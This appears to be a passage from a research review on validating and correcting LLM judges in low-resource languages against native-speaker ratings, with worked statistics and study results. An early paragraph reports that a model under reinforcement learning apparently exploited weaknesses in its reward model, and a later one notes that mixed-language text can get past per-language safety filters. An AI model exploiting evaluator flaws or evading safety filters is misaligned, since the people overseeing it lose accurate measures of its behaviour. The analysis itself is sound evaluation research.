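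A model can also agree well with AI-made labels but poorly with people. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen3 14B to label pairs, it matched 71.2% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from an AI model, but only 47.2% of those in HH-RLHF, which come from people. Part of the shortfall reflects difficult pairs, since human annotators also agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. But a classifier trained on 500 of the human labels did better than chance, at 57% to 62%.

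Reinforcement learning makes shared faults more dangerous because the model keeps producing new answers and learning which ones the evaluator overrates. In the largest run by Dang and colleagues, with 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, performance fell sharply after half a pass through the data. They suspect the model had found weaknesses in the reward model, perhaps in the additional languages. A judge with the same weaknesses could have missed this decline.

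Doğruöz and colleagues recommend that anyone using an LLM judge in a low-resource language also have people rate at least a small part of the data. This matters more when the judge's ratings are used to train a model than when they are used for an ordinary benchmark, because training pushes the model toward answers the judge rates highly.

### A direct comparison with native-speaker labels

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model on AI labels and another on native-speaker labels in the same low-resource language, then had native speakers compare the results. The closest evidence is indirect. In *MENLO*, a chatbot improved when trained with a reward model based on native-speaker ratings, but the study covered widely used languages. Xia and colleagues compared models trained on correct and incorrect labels, but in English and mostly with artificial errors.

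Such an experiment would use the same prompts and the same pairs of answers for both copies, so that only the labels differ. A separate group of native speakers would judge the results without knowing which copy wrote which answer. This final comparison is fairly cheap, since with 400 verdicts a 55–45 split is two standard errors from an even one. Paying native speakers to label the training pairs would cost more, and training a third copy on a mix of AI labels and a few hundred human ones would test how much of that cost is necessary.

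## Checking and correcting an LLM judge in each language

A developer who wants to use an LLM judge in Nepali or Yoruba first has to find out how well it works in that language, and many researchers skip this step. Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, and found 650 papers on LLM judges. Only 49 also matched search terms for low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate text.

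Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge's verdicts with people's judgments or known correct labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge agreed with itself, and eight reported no check at all. Three of those eight used judges in low-resource languages. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and defended the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual ability. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three models score answers in Yoruba without any human ratings. Thakur and colleagues (2025) used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated its preferences as correct.

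Researchers sometimes fail to check a judge in the languages that most need it. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a test set already existed. Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that researchers still validate judges mostly in English, but their table lists 15 of the 23 papers as having checked every language they covered. Of the 19 papers with at least one language in classes 0 to 3, ten checked all their languages. The other nine left some or all languages unchecked, or didn't specify which ones they had checked.

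Fifteen of the 33 papers also relied on a single family of models, although the best judge can differ between languages. On the MEMERAG sentences, GPT-4o-mini was 6 to 8 points more accurate than Llama and Qwen in English, but Qwen was the most accurate in German, Spanish and French.

Doğruöz and colleagues recommend validating the judge in every language, having people rate at least part of the data, checking whether a conventional metric would work equally well, and considering culture and subject area in addition to language. Their checklist for researchers also includes reporting results from several judges, giving a confidence estimate for each language, and describing the raters' language skills and expertise.

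### What a native-speaker sample buys

The simplest check is to have native speakers rate a random sample of the answers that the judge will score. If the two agree on a share p of n answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If agreement is 80% on a sample of 100 answers, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. With 400 answers, the margin is about 4 points. Comparing two languages takes more data because both figures are uncertain. With 100 answers in each language, the margin for the difference is about 12 points, so 80% agreement in Hindi and 72% in Nepali could easily come from a judge that is equally good in both languages.

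Here, n is the number of answers, not ratings. Having three people rate each of 100 answers gives a more stable standard, but n is still 100. Rating 400 answers three times each in 20 languages takes 24,000 ratings, about a quarter of the number collected for *PARIKSHA*.

A random sample may also contain too few bad answers to measure how often the judge catches them. If 5% of answers are bad, a sample of 100 will have about five. A judge that catches three of them could have a true detection rate from about 15% to 95%. A developer can add answers from a weak model to get a better estimate of this rate, but should leave them out when calculating the judge's overall agreement.

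A judge that agrees well with people on one criterion may not on another. When Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of summaries with people's, kappa was 0.42 for whether a summary assumed someone's gender but only 0.03 for its quality. The sample therefore has to cover each criterion the judge will score.

### Correcting an average

The same sample can correct a system's average score:

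corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge gives a system's 2,000 Nepali answers an average score of 3.9. Native speakers rate a random 100 of them, and their ratings average 3.1, while the judge's scores for the same 100 average 4.0. The judge's average is 0.9 too high on the sample, so the corrected average for all 2,000 answers is 3.9 − 0.9, or 3.0. Debiased DPO applies the same idea to a training loss.

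The developer could simply use the native speakers' 3.1 instead. Which figure is more precise depends on how closely the judge's scores follow theirs. Suppose native speakers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the judge's have one of 1.0, and the two correlate at r. The differences between them then have a variance of

1.2² + 1.0² − 2 × r × 1.2 × 1.0

With r = 0.8, the corrected average has a margin of error of about 0.14, compared with 0.24 for the native speakers' average alone. With r = 0.3, the margin grows to about 0.26, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A correlation this low is realistic, since GPT-6.1's correlation with native speakers' ratings in *MENLO* was 0.30.

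Even a good correction of a judge's average score can leave individual scores wrong. If the judge scores one point too high on average, subtracting a point from every score corrects the average, but any score that wasn't exactly one point too high will still be wrong.

| Answer | Native speakers | Judge | Judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
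| Mean | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The corrected mean is exactly right, but the judge still ranks answer 2 above the two better answers, so a preference dataset built from the corrected scores would contain the same wrong labels as before. One of the original scores matched the native speakers' score, but none of the corrected scores does.

A correction for a whole language can also be wrong for individual systems. In Odia, GPT-4 scored 14 models an average of 1.96 points higher than native speakers did. Subtracting 1.96 from each model's score would leave GPT-3.5-Turbo with 2.64, though native speakers gave it 0, and would lower Navarasa to 1.24, though they gave it 2.40. To compare systems fairly, a developer needs a sample of human-rated answers from each one.

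### A separate threshold for each language

A language offset takes less work to correct because measuring it requires only parallel content. The developer scores the same answers, translated into each language, and then either subtracts each language's offset or sets separate thresholds. On Safety prompts, Zhou and colleagues found that Skywork-LLaMA's median score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. A single threshold halfway between those medians would accept fewer than half the answers in English and more than half in Hindi, while separate thresholds at the medians would accept half in each.

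The thresholds should come from parallel content rather than from the system's own answers. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's English answers are good but only 40% of its Hindi answers are. Setting each language's threshold at the median score of these answers would accept half of them in each language. At least 10 of every 100 Hindi answers would then pass despite being bad, and at least 30 of every 100 English answers would fail despite being good.

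A single adjustment per language may also be too crude. The gap between Qwen 2.5 72B's highest- and lowest-scored languages was nearly twice as wide on Chat-Hard as on Safety, so each kind of prompt may need its own adjustment. These adjustments don't change the order of two answers in the same language, so they can't correct a judge's wrong rankings.

Separate thresholds also require software to identify the language of each text. Zhou and colleagues warn that this identification can fail when a text mixes languages, which makes separate thresholds a weak safeguard when users have a reason to get around a safety filter.

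### Judges trained on multilingual data

Training can in principle improve how a judge ranks answers as well as how high or low it scores them. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) trained Hercule, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, on Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. According to the summary by Doğruöz and colleagues, Hercule typically beat much larger models that had no such training. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the language. Versions trained on a single language did better than one trained on all six.

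Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, studied when this kind of training helps. They translated 100,000 scored English examples into Spanish and Basque and trained several judges on them. They call Basque low-resource because current open models handle it poorly, although Doğruöz and colleagues list it in class 4.

They tested the judges on two datasets, RECON and FLASK. RECON resembles the training data. GPT-4o wrote the answers in RECON to deserve particular scores from 1 to 5, and the judges' scores are compared with those intended scores. FLASK differs more from the training data, and its comparison scores come from people. The table gives the correlation with these scores before and after training for two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque.

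| Judge and test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, RECON | 0.53 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.74 |
| Latxa 70B, RECON | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| Latxa 8B, FLASK | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, FLASK | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

Training improved both models on data similar to what they were trained on, but made the larger one, the 70B model, worse on FLASK in all three languages. The 70B model also gave more answers the top score after each pass through the training data, so training may have inflated its scores. The size of the smaller model's gain in Basque is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists its starting correlation on RECON as 0.75 instead of 0.46.

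M-Prometheus shows a similar weakness. It reached 0.69 on RECON in Basque but only 0.23 on FLASK, below Prometheus 2's 0.32. GPT-5.2, with no special training, reached 0.61. A developer without examples that closely resemble the intended task is therefore probably better off with a strong general model.

Neither test used native speakers' ratings of Basque answers. RECON's standard came from GPT-4o's instructions, and Zubiaga and colleagues translated FLASK's answers by machine and kept the original human scores. The results show that a judge can learn to apply a scoring scheme to Basque text, which is easier than noticing what a Basque speaker would find unnatural.

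Training a model that already knew Basque on English examples gave a correlation of 0.76 on RECON, while training an ordinary Llama on Basque translations gave 0.72. Developers working in other languages may also not need to translate the training data if a good model of the language exists.

### Voting across languages and models

Voting is meant to remove judges' random mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If instead all three judge the same 15 of every 100 answers wrongly, and make their other five mistakes independently, the majority is right only 84% of the time. Models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes, especially about a culture that their training data barely covers.

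A developer can also have one judge assess an answer in several languages and take the majority verdict. This can reduce accuracy when the judge is much better in one language than in the others. If the judge is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in each of two other languages, and its mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) tested voting and a more elaborate alternative. In the alternative, the judge translates an item into other languages, gives a verdict with reasons in each, and then reads them all before judging again. It stops when the verdicts largely agree or after three rounds. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on five tests in which right and wrong answers were equally likely.

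| Test | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Reconsider in one language | Reconsider across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

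Voting reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing on two tests and raised it by about one percentage point on the other three. The judge may make the same mistakes in several languages, or the handling of tied votes may have contributed to the drop on XCOPA. Random mistakes alone can't explain that drop, because a majority of independent verdicts that are each right 59% of the time should be right more often than that.

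Having the judge reconsider across languages added 1.4 to 6.0 points, but having it reconsider in a single language achieved part of that gain with less computation. Stronger judges also gained a little, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA. The gains on XCOPA were larger in mid-resource languages and in those Fu and Lu count as low-resource (Estonian, Haitian Creole and Quechua). But the method relies on the judge's own translations, which are likely to be worst in the languages where its judgments most need improving.

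The consistency figures are harder to trust. Fu and Lu report that GPT-4.1 was right on 94.6% of the story endings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 across languages. At that accuracy, verdicts in two languages must match at least 89% of the time on average, which implies a kappa of at least 0.78 if right and wrong endings are equally common. The published kappa must therefore come from other data or a different calculation.

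Consistency is also a poor target. When the judge continued past three rounds, its verdicts became more consistent across languages but less accurate.

### Instructions and prompting strategies

Changing the prompt is easy, but the effect depends on the judge. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested nine prompting strategies with four open models in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of strategy explained 1.2%, and the interaction between the two explained 5.6%. The interaction measures how much a strategy's effect differs between judges.

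Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised the scores Gemma 3 27B gave by 0.83 points on average and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, so a large drop is probably a mistake. Gemma's rise is less impressive because its scores with the basic English prompt were unusually low, averaging 2.29 out of 5 on answers to questions.

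Higher scores don't necessarily mean better judging. Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges with human ratings of machine translations involving African languages, and the table gives the rank correlations.

| Strategy | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role as an expert evaluator in the language | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English instructions | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
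| Translated instructions | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translate the text into English, then judge | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Assigning the judge a role worked better than plain English instructions for all four models, though only very slightly for Gemma, so this strategy may transfer between judges better than the score changes suggest. Translated instructions worked best for Gemma and worst for Aya. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts in only some languages, so clumsy wording may explain part of Aya's decline.

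Translating a text into English before judging it worked poorly. This is unsurprising when the task is to assess a translation, because the extra step can hide grammatical errors in the text. Translating first might do less harm when the judge is checking facts. The study had no human ratings outside English for summaries, question answering or mathematics.

English instructions are a sensible starting point. Zubiaga and colleagues found that judges trained and tested with English rubrics matched RECON's scores better than judges trained on fully translated material, though the advantage largely disappeared on FLASK. Liu and colleagues found that translating Jev's instructions made little difference to its verdicts but made the input 14% to 39% longer. A developer who has native-speaker ratings can test English and translated instructions on the same sample.

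### Keeping or passing on uncertain verdicts

Some judges output a confidence level with each verdict, so a developer can discard the doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues measured Jev's confidence as the probability of its chosen verdict. The table shows how many of the verdicts that passed each confidence threshold were correct. The share of verdicts kept is in brackets.

| Minimum confidence | Exam answers | Pairs in MENLO | Single ratings in MENLO |
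|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% (100%) | 74.6% (100%) | 35.9% (100%) |
| 0.7 | 94.9% (82%) | 78.7% (82%) | 46.9% (30%) |
| 0.9 | 98.5% (47%) | 84.0% (53%) | 62.9% (4%) |
| 0.95 | 99.2% (28%) | 86.7% (38%) | 69.3% (2%) |

Selection works well for exam answers and tolerably for pairs. For single ratings, it throws away almost everything before accuracy reaches even 70%.

For training data, discarding pairs also loses information. By the label-noise calculation for random mistakes, the MENLO pairs kept at a threshold of 0.7 are worth about 11% more than the full set. At 0.9 the gain almost disappears, and at 0.95 the kept pairs are worth about 15% less than the full set. A strict threshold probably also removes most of the close calls, which could teach a model finer distinctions.

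These results pool all the languages, which could hide serious problems in individual languages. If Jev is less confident in Yoruba than in English, a single confidence threshold will remove most of the Yoruba data. If it is just as confident but wrong more often, the threshold will keep more wrong labels. Developers should therefore report the share of labels kept and the accuracy for each language separately.

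A developer can pass doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge instead of discarding them. Liu and colleagues sent roughly the least confident 10% of Jev's exam verdicts to GPT-6.1, which raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen verdicts raised it only to 90.2%. Sending the least confident ones closed about half the accuracy gap between Jev and GPT-6.1, at roughly an eighth of the cost of using GPT-6.1 for every verdict.

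The same method barely helped when the standard was human opinion. On the MENLO pairs, passing doubtful cases to GPT-6.1 left accuracy unchanged at 74.6%, and passing them to Qwen3.8-27B raised it to 75.0%. A second judge can correct the first only where it has knowledge the first lacks, and GPT-6.1's advantage was on exam questions.

Native speakers could rate the doubtful cases instead, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this. But those ratings couldn't replace the random sample, because they wouldn't show how often the judge is wrong when it is confident.

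### When to use native speakers or a conventional metric

Doğruöz and colleagues advise using an LLM judge only when no existing metric is as good or better. For example, a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem in any language. For translation, metrics such as chrF count the character sequences that an output shares with a human reference. These metrics give low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference, but they can reveal that a text is in the wrong variety of a language, which a judge might overlook.

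Metrics trained for a specific task can also beat a prompted judge. Qian and colleagues (2024) tested models on translations in eight language pairs, including Nepali, Sinhala and Marathi, and found that prompted LLMs generally did worse than smaller models trained to rate translations. But Niklaus and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges matched human ratings better than several established metrics did on translations among English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. Native speakers' ratings of a sample can show which works better in a particular language, since both the judge and the metric can be tested against them.

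Open-ended answers rarely have a suitable reference, so the choice is usually between the judge and native speakers. Native speakers should decide where their sample shows the judge doing little better than chance, or where a wrong verdict could cause serious harm. They are also safer for questions about local culture and whether the wording sounds natural, on which judges have often done badly. Using native speakers need not be expensive when the aim is to evaluate a system rather than label training data. In the Nepali example, 100 native-speaker ratings alone were enough to place the system's average within about a quarter of a point.
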